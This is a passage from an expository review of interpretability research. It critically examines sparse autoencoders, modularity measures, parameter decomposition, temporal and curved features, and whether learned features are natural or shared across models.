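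loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × (sum of all |Jᵢⱼ|)

where k is the number of active latents in each SAE. With dictionaries of tens of thousands of latents, the full table would be far too large to compute for every token. But only active latents count, so with k = 32 there are at most 1,024 entries, and training takes about twice as long as for a single ordinary SAE.

The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobian on Pythia-410M. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and readability scores were similar. A Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes, but for 97.7 percent of feature pairs it also predicted the effect of a large change almost exactly.

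Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network with random weights. The connections were much sparser in the trained network, and the penalty also made more difference there. Sparse connections therefore appear to be a better sign of learned structure than readability scores. The penalty applies to each token separately, so a latent could have few connections on every token and still have many in total if its connections change with the context. The method also covers only one MLP layer at a time.

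*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a penalty for crosscoders, dictionaries that use a single sparse code to reconstruct several layers at once. The penalty targets latents that feed the same neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from one latent and −1 from another. Its output is 1, but separately the latents would produce 2 and 0, so we can't explain the neuron by adding up the effects of its inputs.

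For each neuron and token, the penalty adds up the absolute contributions of all latents except the one that contributes most. If three latents contribute 6, 3 and 1, the dominant one has a 60 percent share and the penalty applies to the other two, which total 4. The dominant latent can change from one token to the next, so a neuron may still respond to many things over a whole text.

In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the average dominant share rose from 30 to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised it to 92 percent but increased the error by 25 percent. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron of a middle layer preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 percent without the penalty.

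The penalty harmed the crosscoder more than the rise in reconstruction error indicates. A setting that raised the error by about 20 percent halved the share of the model's performance that the crosscoder recovered in that layer.

The team also applied the penalty to a small transformer trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers already know how such a network works. It represents each number as an angle and combines the angles using identities such as

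cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network therefore needs sines as well as cosines, and each neuron carries at least one of each. A single wave shows why one component isn't enough. A wave that peaks at an angle φ can be written as

cos(a − φ) = cos φ cos a + sin φ sin a

If φ is 45 degrees, the cosine and sine have equal weights, so neither can account for more than half of the total.

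A penalty that concentrates each neuron on one latent should therefore fail here if pushed too far, and it did. The reconstruction error rose dramatically once the average dominant share passed 60 percent. This result is informative because the share could have reached 92 percent with little added error, and the method would then have produced a simple account of a network known not to work that way. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with too few active latents, by contrast, the reconstruction error did not indicate a problem.

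The check doesn't show that the dominant latents in the story model are natural features. Each neuron there may have one main input at a time, but a crosscoder can also reduce interactions by merging features that act together, such as "blue" and "square", into one latent. The readability scores barely changed with the penalty, and we couldn't use them to distinguish these explanations anyway, since "blue square" is easy to describe.

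### Are the features closer to the true ones?

Gao argues that sparse connections bring features closer to the true concepts, because behaviour that once required many entangled SAE latents now has a simple description. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work whose circuits contained thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of edges, but those circuits came from other models and tasks. The 16-fold difference comes from the matched comparison between a sparse model and the neurons of a dense one, not its SAE latents. The contrast may also shrink with better tools, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary models are about as sparse in neurons as in SAE latents.

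Even a fair comparison of size would show only that the description is simpler. A network trained under pressure to use few weights will find one arrangement that does so, but there may be many. A better test, as with ordinary models, is whether sparse models trained from different seeds develop matching neurons. We can't tell this from small circuits within one model.

It is also unclear whether a sparse model uses the same concepts as a dense one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a dense model to make its attention sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40 to 50 percent, though this is above chance. The team doesn't regard this as a failure, because they aimed to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to understand the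 original model.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They grouped the connections in each circuit by layer, type of component and role in the proof, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups in a dense model with those in a model with 75 percent of its weights at zero. The overlap, which is the number of shared groups divided by the number appearing in either list, was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. This means the two models shared about three of their top ten groups.

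With random tie-breaking, the two top-ten lists of attention heads shared fewer than one head on average. The overlap had at first seemed far higher, at about eight heads, but many heads had equal scores and the procedure had broken ties by their position in the model.

Low overlap between numbered heads is weak evidence of a real difference, because separately trained models can do the same job in different heads. The groups of connections avoid this problem, but they don't show what a component represents, and two models might also do the same work in different layers. In the example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the two models used different components but followed the same broad path, in which a head selects an earlier position and copies information from it, and later MLP layers turn that information into the next step.

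The OpenAI team's results also suggest that sparse and dense models behave alike. Both predict the same tokens poorly, and they agree about as closely as two dense models with different seeds. Dense models of similar ability also make errors on long nested lists, as we would expect if they count brackets by averaging, like the sparse circuit. This doesn't prove that they share a mechanism, because other ways of counting might also fail on long lists. But an algorithm could recur even if its parts do not. A sparse model could then show researchers what kind of computation to look for in a dense one, but not which features to expect there.

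## Looking for separate modules and separable mechanisms

If a network consisted of groups of units that worked mostly independently, researchers could study each group by itself instead of tracing every feature through the whole network. Such groups are called modules, and a network can be modular in two senses. It is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections within them and few between them. It is functionally modular if different groups do different jobs.

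We can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, for example as the share of total squared weight that is on connections within groups. In a layer with four equal groups, this share is about 25 percent if the weights are unrelated to the groups and 100 percent if the groups are disconnected from each other.

Measuring functional modularity takes an intervention. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability but spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into an index:

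index = smaller targeted loss − larger collateral loss

Negative values count as zero. Suppose removing group A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task 1 and 5 on task 2, while removing group B lowers it by 10 points on task 1 and 50 on task 2. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

A network can be structurally modular without any division of labour. For example, two disconnected halves might both recognise every kind of image and average their answers. A network can also perform separate computations without having separate modules. If two computations run through a linear layer, rotating the layer's axes makes every neuron take part in both and adds connections where there were none. The computations are still separable, but separating them requires knowing the rotation.

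### Specialised weights from a sparsity penalty

A penalty on the weights can produce a division of labour in a network without built-in modules. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on pairs of seven-digit binary inputs, a and b. Each network had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once, in separate blocks of outputs. An L1 penalty pushed the weights towards zero.

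To find the weights behind each rule, the team set one weight at a time to zero and measured the change in each block of outputs. For each rule, they kept roughly the quarter of weights in each layer with the largest effect, or fewer if fewer had any effect, and removed the rest. Across 30 runs, these subnetworks kept much of their accuracy on their own rule and lost accuracy on the others.

The drop in performance on the other rules is partly built in. Each output weight feeds the outputs for only one rule, so it can't be among the weights kept for another. The subnetwork for addition therefore has no connections to the multiplication outputs and would fail at multiplication however the hidden layers were organised.

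The hidden layers provide better evidence. The team used a score that rises as each weight's influence concentrates on fewer rules. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak one and 0.883 with one five times as strong. The first layer remained much more mixed. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without making many of them exactly zero, produced larger subnetworks and less specialisation in the deeper layers. The tasks were the same in every case, so how separate the rules' weights were depended on the penalty.

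The team also connected the subnetworks in new ways. In one arrangement, the addition subnetwork computed a + b and the multiplication subnetwork multiplied the result by a. In another, separate subnetworks computed a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added them. With the stronger penalties, both arrangements computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network, without retraining. Recombination also worked without a penalty, though with larger subnetworks. These results show that the parts are reusable, but not that the full network computes a(a + b) in either of these ways. The researchers chose the rules and gave them separate outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could find divisions that nobody had specified.

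### Groups that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, fixed the number of modules but not what each one would do. They divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four groups and kept only the most active group on for each image. Two extra terms in the training loss rewarded a clear winner for each image and equal use of the groups across images. Only the ordinary classification loss used the image labels.

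The classifier was 57.8 percent accurate on 100 kinds of image, compared with 58.8 percent for an ordinary network. Knowing which group won provided 0.649 nats of information about the class, out of a possible 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). Knowing which group was most active provided only 0.036 nats in the ordinary network and 0.049 in a network trained to concentrate its weights within the groups, so by this measure structural modularity produced almost no specialisation.

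However, the penalty itself favors something close to a high score. The two extra terms reward groups that carry information about the image, and images of the same class tend to produce similar activity. Removing a group is a more independent test. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it used most, then compared the damage to a group's own classes with the damage to all the others.

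| Network | Extra damage to own classes, second hidden layer | Extra damage to own classes, third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Weights concentrated within groups | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Competing groups | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

Even the ordinary network shows a gap, because removing the neurons most active for a class hurts that class. Competition barely widened this gap in the second layer but widened it considerably in the third. By this measure, the network with concentrated weights looks more specialised than the others in the second layer, although its classes were spread unevenly, over the equivalent of only 2.5 groups. The two measures of functional modularity therefore rank the networks differently.

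The groupings partly reappeared in separate runs. When two classes shared a group in a network with four groups, they also shared one in a separately trained network with eight groups 28 percent of the time. This figure would be about 14 percent by chance, and about 48 percent if the eight groups came from splitting each of the four in half. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. So competition produces groups that partly reflect structure in the images, but much of the grouping changes from run to run.

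### Separate computations in shared neurons

Both of these methods change how a network is trained. Saha and colleagues instead looked for modules in trained networks, and allowed a module to be a set of directions rather than a set of neurons. They trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. Two of the tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have little in common.

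The team looked for two subspaces, each sufficient for one task, under three increasingly loose rules. The first required the subspaces to consist of separate neurons. The second allowed a rotation but kept the subspaces perpendicular, and the third, which the team calls linear modularity, also allowed other angles. They then removed each subspace at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. One set of networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and the other used tanh, which squeezes each neuron's value between −1 and 1.

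| What a module may be | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| A set of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| A set of directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| A set of directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Someone who examined only the neurons of the tanh networks would conclude that the networks had no modules. A better search for sets of neurons raised the index only to 0.08.

The controls matter because a flexible enough change of axes might separate anything. When one task contained the other or shared its main computation, the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. In a second experiment, networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned change of axes had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts. When the team shuffled the correct answers before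 learning the axes, the index was 0.010. These results are good evidence that the separation was already in the networks.

The motion and colour experiment also shows why intervention is necessary. The team found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion or colour signal well, but removing one changed accuracy by less than half a percent. The network carried information along these directions without depending on them. By contrast, removing a 15-dimensional subspace for motion reduced accuracy on motion by about 39 percent and on colour by less than 4 percent.

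The evidence is weaker for pretrained vision and language models. Saha and colleagues separated the content of pictures from their artistic style, and the meaning of sentences from their grammar, but checked the result by looking at which examples were close together in each subspace. This shows that the information can be separated, but it doesn't show that the model computes with it separately.

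The researchers also named the two functions before looking for them. These labels determine the axes, as sparsity does in an SAE, so the method can test a proposed division but can't show which divisions a network would have if nobody had proposed one.

### Splitting a classifier without changing its decisions

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a trained classifier can be replaced by smaller networks, one for each class. They left the weights unchanged and searched for the neurons or channels that each class needed. To pass, the split had to meet three conditions:

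- It changes at most 10 percent of decisions on the fifth of inputs where the original classifier is least certain.
- No two of the smaller networks overlap by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each smaller network leaves out at least 30 percent of the original.

Uncertain inputs make this a stricter test than overall accuracy, which can stay high while many borderline decisions change.

A small BERT language model passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The split changed 5.2 percent of borderline decisions, the largest overlap was 0.36, and each part left out half of the network. But the same kind of model failed when it sorted news stories into four topics, where the split changed 21 percent of decisions. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer called DeiT, also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models split well and vision models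 don't, but success on one of two language tasks is weak evidence for such a general claim.

The networks must have limited overlap because a method could otherwise pass by finding nearly the same network each time. On the encyclopedia task, one standard pruning method changed less than 1 percent of borderline decisions, but its 14 networks overlapped by 0.99.

Lee and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that the ability to be split is a property of the trained network rather than of the search procedure. When they started the search from the network's largest weights instead of treating all units equally, the BERT model that had passed also failed, with 12.7 percent of decisions changed and an overlap of 0.92. A failure may therefore mean only that the search missed a split, though a pass does show that one exists.

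### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition doesn't require researchers to name the jobs first. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that sum to the original weights, and looks for parts that each implement one mechanism, meaning a piece of the computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms because training encodes them there.

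There are endless ways to write a set of weights as a sum, so the method makes three demands. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define them as follows:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each part involves as few layers, and as few independent directions within them, as possible.

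Treating the whole network as one part would be faithful and need only one part per input, but that part wouldn't be simple. The parts would be simple if each weight were its own part, but most inputs would then need a great many of them.

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), makes each part as large as the network itself, which takes a lot of memory. It uses gradients to estimate which parts matter most on an input, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. The estimates can be poor, and researchers have to choose the number of parts in advance.

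Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) builds each weight matrix from simpler pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the activations along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount of another direction, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. A small additional network estimates how important each piece is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

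m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece (g = 1) always stays fully on, while an unimportant one (g = 0) can take any strength. The output must stay nearly the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importance values low.

This requirement discourages the feature splitting described earlier. Suppose a layer outputs every point in a plane unchanged. We might try to describe it with three pieces that each copy the part of the input along one direction, at 0, 120 or 240 degrees. For an input at 0 degrees, the first piece alone gives the right output, but if the other two are also on, the output is 1.5 times too large. The pieces fail the random test and don't add up to the original weights, whereas two pieces along perpendicular directions pass both tests.

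### Networks with known mechanisms

Decompositions can be checked against ground truth in toy networks, whose designers know what each weight should do. One such network compresses five features into two dimensions and then recovers them, so it should have one mechanism for each feature. SPD could use up to 20 parts but used only five. Their directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were 99.3 percent of the true lengths. APD's parts were about 10 percent too short.

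Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a layer that passes the two-dimensional activations on unchanged. SPD correctly found the same five pieces and two more for the new layer, while APD failed. This is direct evidence that SPD can find the right number of mechanisms without being given that number.

The right answer was less obvious in a third network, which computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods divided the weights entering the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. For the weights leaving the neurons, APD again found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 pieces that act together as a single block. The researchers, who had not been sure in advance which was correct, now favour the single block, partly because SPD reproduces the original computation more cleanly. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice for the number of active parts.

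But SPD's answer also depends on the strength of its penalty on importance. When the penalty was too strong, SPD too split the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per function. The output error rose when this happened, which can alert researchers that the parts reflect the penalty. Still, the example shows that researchers can disagree about the true division even in a designed network.

### A language model without an answer key

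Language models have no such answer key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a stricter version of the method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD tries random strengths for the unimportant pieces, but it also searches for the combination of strengths that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. It also penalizes pieces that are needed too often.

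The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed for each token. Keeping only the needed pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 21 percent. The original model was at about that loss after 12 percent of its training.

The pieces also withstand a short search better than a long one. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, it was 25, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because the search can exploit faint noise in circuits that play no real role, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

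The evidence for the number of pieces is stronger. When the team varied the capacity from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a stricter count than the one above), while transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given. The team reports that only 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had several matches in the largest, compared with 57 percent for a transcoder. That comparison is less convincing because VPD's pieces differ greatly from run to run, and pieces with no match lower the share with several matches.

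Some of the pieces cut across attention heads, even though heads look like ready-made modules. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and several others do so to a lesser extent. VPD found one piece in the query weights and one in the key weights that together produce this behaviour across heads, so the functional unit here doesn't coincide with a single head. The query piece was the only one in that layer whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

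The team also edited a single piece that is active just before the model completes an emoticon such as ":)". They added a multiple of the direction for the letter "o" to the piece's output direction, and the model began to complete emoticons with "o". Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The edit shows that some pieces have a specific causal role, but not how many do, because the team picked this example for seeming to involve few pieces.

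### Whether another run finds the same pieces

The team repeated the decomposition with a different seed and compared each piece with its closest counterpart. The table gives the average cosine.

| What the team compared | Average best cosine between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, pieces grouped into larger parts | 0.32 |
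| Transcoders trained to imitate each layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |

Whole pieces score low partly because the measure is stricter. The cosine between two pieces is the product of the cosines between their two directions, so a pair that scores 0.7 on both scores only 0.49 overall. The fairest comparison with transcoders uses the written directions alone. On that measure, VPD does slightly better than transcoders trained on the same kind of goal, but much worse than those trained in the usual way. Its agreement is well above the 0.13 of untrained pieces, so the runs do have something in common.

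Some disagreement between runs about individual pieces may be harmless. In the toy network with the added layer, any two perpendicular directions describe that layer equally well, so different runs can return different pieces for the same mechanism. Grouping the pieces should then make the runs agree, but it barely helped on the language model. The reason may be the grouping method, which the team didn't tune carefully.

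Bushnaq and colleagues consider another explanation, that the network has no single correct set of mechanisms. Many different decompositions might satisfy all the demands and describe the computation faithfully. They prefer a faithful decomposition to a repeatable one, which is reasonable for someone who wants to predict or edit a model. But if this explanation is right, the individual pieces of a decomposition aren't natural features in the sense used here, however well the decomposition works.

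## Features that change over time or form curves

Splitting, absorption and disagreement between runs could mean that sparsity recovers much, but not all, of a network's structure. A more serious objection is that a sparse dictionary assumes the wrong kind of structure. If so, more latents or better training won't fix the problem.

An SAE relies on three assumptions that people often treat as one. It assumes that each feature is a single number, that later layers can read this number linearly (by measuring the activations along one direction), and that the activations are the sum of every feature's direction multiplied by that feature's number.

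The assumption about sums doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that respond to any furry animal read the furriness direction. All 1,050 features are single numbers that the model reads linearly. But the elephant feature alone accounts for the whole activation, and so do the elephant's 50 attributes together, so adding both gives twice the activation. A dictionary of animals makes the furriness circuit look like hundreds of small connections, and a dictionary of attributes makes the elephant circuit look like many small connections too.

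The circuits that single out the elephant direction would be hard to recognise in a list of attributes, even though one could argue that the attributes are the real units because this model can't represent an elephant without them. If real networks work like this, that is a reason to start from the computation, as parameter decomposition does, rather than from the activations.

### What the model has already read

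SAEs also make an assumption about time, because they process each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that minimising an SAE's loss amounts to finding the most probable codes for a text under the prior

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where R is the sparsity penalty and T is the number of tokens. The prior has a separate factor for each token, so it treats the features at one token as independent of those at every other. It also expects about the same number of active features throughout the text.

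Language model activations don't behave this way. In two models, the team found that activations varied along more dimensions as a text went on. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80 percent of the variance in a token's activations. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, 500 unrelated vectors would explain only about 22 percent.

An SAE with this prior can still find features that persist across tokens. If it reconstructed every token's activations perfectly, it would preserve all the correlations between tokens. But when several codes fit about equally well, its training objective doesn't favor the one that changes least from token to token.

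The team's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes the activations at token t as

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

The predictable part, pₜ, is roughly a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current token. The novel part, nₜ, is an ordinary sparse code for whatever remains. Only the novel part is required to be sparse and assumed to be independent over time. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this weaker assumption may be wrong.

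On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. To see what each part contained, the team split the activations into slowly and quickly changing components with equal energy, then scored each code's similarity to each component from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
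| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Some of this separation is built into the method, because an average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly. Sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, are a better test. The SAE codes grouped the words according to the misleading reading, while the predictable codes reflected the correct one.

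In another experiment, the model read a long random walk through a small network of words and had to infer which words were neighbours. Replacing the predictable code with that of another word changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words. The same edit didn't work with the other codes. But the predictable code isn't sparse, so its advantage may come from holding more information than the SAE codes rather than from a better assumption about time.

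The method also worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, where the predictable part didn't come to dominate as it had in middle layers. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer useful, which might make an ordinary SAE the better choice there.

Other researchers have proposed different temporal priors. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) favours latents that change smoothly over a text. In a text made by joining passages on unrelated subjects, different latents switched on at the boundaries, although some stayed active into the next passage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns a timescale for each feature. It builds on the observation that a feature's earlier activity helps to reconstruct later tokens, an effect that disappeared in a control with shuffled activations. The evidence that features persist is therefore fairly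 good, but it doesn't determine which temporal prior to use.

### A number stored on a curve

Some features seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes separates it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its possible vertical positions. The team found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles.

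*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. A single line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart, while 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions.

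A linear probe still predicted the count accurately (R² = 0.985), so being able to read a quantity linearly doesn't show that the network stores it along one direction.

The model uses this curve. When the team changed the activations within the six dimensions to match another count, the model's prediction of whether to break the line changed. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with a similar curve for the line width, which lets the model detect that the end of the line is near.

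Gurnee and colleagues' sparse dictionary describes the curve with ten latents, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Usually about two are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. This description is accurate, but no single latent represents the character count, and a single rotation has to be described as a long list of interactions between latents. The researchers call this added difficulty a "complexity tax".

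### Why the number of latents can be misleading

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around a circle. The larger SAEs covered the circle with more and narrower pieces and had slightly lower loss.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose n directions are evenly spaced around the circle, and we rebuild a point halfway between two neighbours. The strengths of the two latents add up to

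1 / cos(180°/n)

This is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. It can never fall below 1, but each extra latent still lowers it slightly. Every case has only one circle, so the number of latents reflects the size of the dictionary, not the number of concepts.

These extra latents may leave fewer for rare features. In one simulation, extra latents kept improving the fit to a single common feature, while every other feature needed only one. A dictionary with 100 million latents then represented just 3 million features. This happens when the gain from dividing the curve more finely shrinks more slowly than the gain from adding rarer features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped dividing the curve further.

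The character-count curve is also a partial exception. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided it into very similar ranges, although some latents also split by line width. They suggest that the ranges are anchored by the start of the line, which has no equivalent on a circle.

An SAE could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of latents that together span the curve's dimensions, instead of dividing the curve into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B with five SAE designs. On average, the SAEs needed far more latents than the curves had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The team argues that some of the disagreement between seeds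 could arise because a curve can be covered in several equally good ways. This fits the earlier finding that unstable latents occupy reproducible subspaces.

Curvature may also explain some of the reconstruction error that remains in large dictionaries. In experiments on 150 artificial surfaces, *The Geometric Wall* (2026) found that the number of dimensions determined how quickly wider dictionaries improved, while curvature determined how much error was left at the largest width.

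### Seven days or a continuous circle

Researchers usually draw these curves through a limited number of points, and the network may not use the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activations steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

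If the circle represented continuous time, late Monday should lie partway towards Tuesday. Stating the time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, too, the activations formed seven clusters once the team removed the shift that the context applied to all seven days.

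Seven latents might be a reasonable description of weekdays. They would leave out the order of the days, but they wouldn't break up a continuous quantity. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour. The result does show that a smooth curve in a plot isn't enough to reject a sparse description.

### Features that multiply

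PolySAE, a design from February 2026, keeps the assumptions that features are single numbers and that they can be read linearly, but allows them to combine in other ways than by addition. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use an ordinary SAE encoder with the decoder

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼcᵢⱼ + (a similar term for groups of three)

Here aᵢ is the direction of latent i, and cᵢⱼ is an extra direction that appears only when latents i and j are both active. In the team's example, the extra direction for "star" and "coffee" helps to represent "Starbucks", which would need a separate latent in an ordinary SAE. Learning a separate direction for every pair would take far too many parameters, so the pairs share a small set of directions. On GPT-2, this makes the SAE only about 3 percent larger.

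Across four language models, PolySAE improved detection of labelled concepts from a single latent by about 8 percent on average, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation with how often the two latents occurred together (r = 0.06), so the interaction terms capture more than which pairs are common. A language model rated 12 percent of 70,000 interactions as very good matches for a combination of the two concepts.

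The steering experiments are only weak evidence that GPT-2 combines features by multiplying them. The team added two latents' directions to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a target word, such as "Keystone" for "Canada" and "oil", became more likely. PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 concepts. But this intervention uses the plain sum aᵢ + aⱼ and leaves out the interaction direction cᵢⱼ, so it shows that PolySAE learned more useful individual directions without testing whether GPT-2 multiplies them. An ordinary dictionary with a "Starbucks" latent could produce the same activations.

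### Another prior, or a list with no end

Defenders of simple priors can reply that these results show what to add next. For curves, the obvious addition is a preference for few active blocks of several directions each, instead of few active latents. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) derives such a design from the assumption that activations are sums of points on a few low-dimensional surfaces. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under their assumptions, a single block can hold a whole multi-dimensional feature.

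In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the idea on 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. The best-matching block explained 77 percent of a feature's variation on average, compared with 36 percent for the best-matching SAE latent. A single latent can't represent a curve, so a fairer comparison is with SAE latents grouped after training, which reached 65 percent. When features tended to occur together, the best grouping method fell to 59 percent, while the blocks stayed at 77 percent. The blocks were also fairly consistent across ten seeds.

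However, some features still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. The team added a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77 to 90 percent. Because every block had three dimensions, one block could also absorb up to three unrelated straight features. Mixing block sizes should have helped, but all four of the team's attempts to train such a model failed. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also starts from the problem that a block with enough room for a concept may not learn it, and adds guidance from the objects in an image.

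This sequence supports the counter-reply that the list of priors may have no natural end. Researchers started with sparsity, then added blocks, which led to competition and a choice of sizes. For images they added guidance from objects, and for time there are at least three rival priors. Each addition is reasonable, but each also gives researchers another choice that can shape the features they find. The dispute over guessing is harder to settle here, because both views are compatible with steady improvement on known failures.

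The two views make different predictions as the list of priors grows. If a few simple priors are enough, a prior designed to fix one failure should also fix others, and features found earlier should still appear when researchers add the next prior. Rival methods, such as the three temporal methods, should also converge on the same features. If the list has no natural end, each new layer or kind of data will need its own prior, and the features will keep changing with each addition.

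The character-count curve would make a good test case, because researchers already know its shape and how the model uses it. A block method given no information about line breaks should put the whole curve in one block. With the same settings, it should also keep simple features separate and recover other curves, such as those for colour. If it worked only when researchers chose a different block size for each concept, they would be supplying the structure that the method was meant to discover.

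## Whether different models share features

Most tests so far compared decompositions of a single network. But if the data determine a feature, it should also appear in networks with different starting weights, architectures or kinds of input. Comparing models is therefore the most direct test of whether a feature depends on the model.

In 2015, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Some features appeared reliably in several networks, but others didn't. Some groups of neurons in two networks spanned the same subspace but divided it along different axes, much like the unstable SAE latents described earlier.

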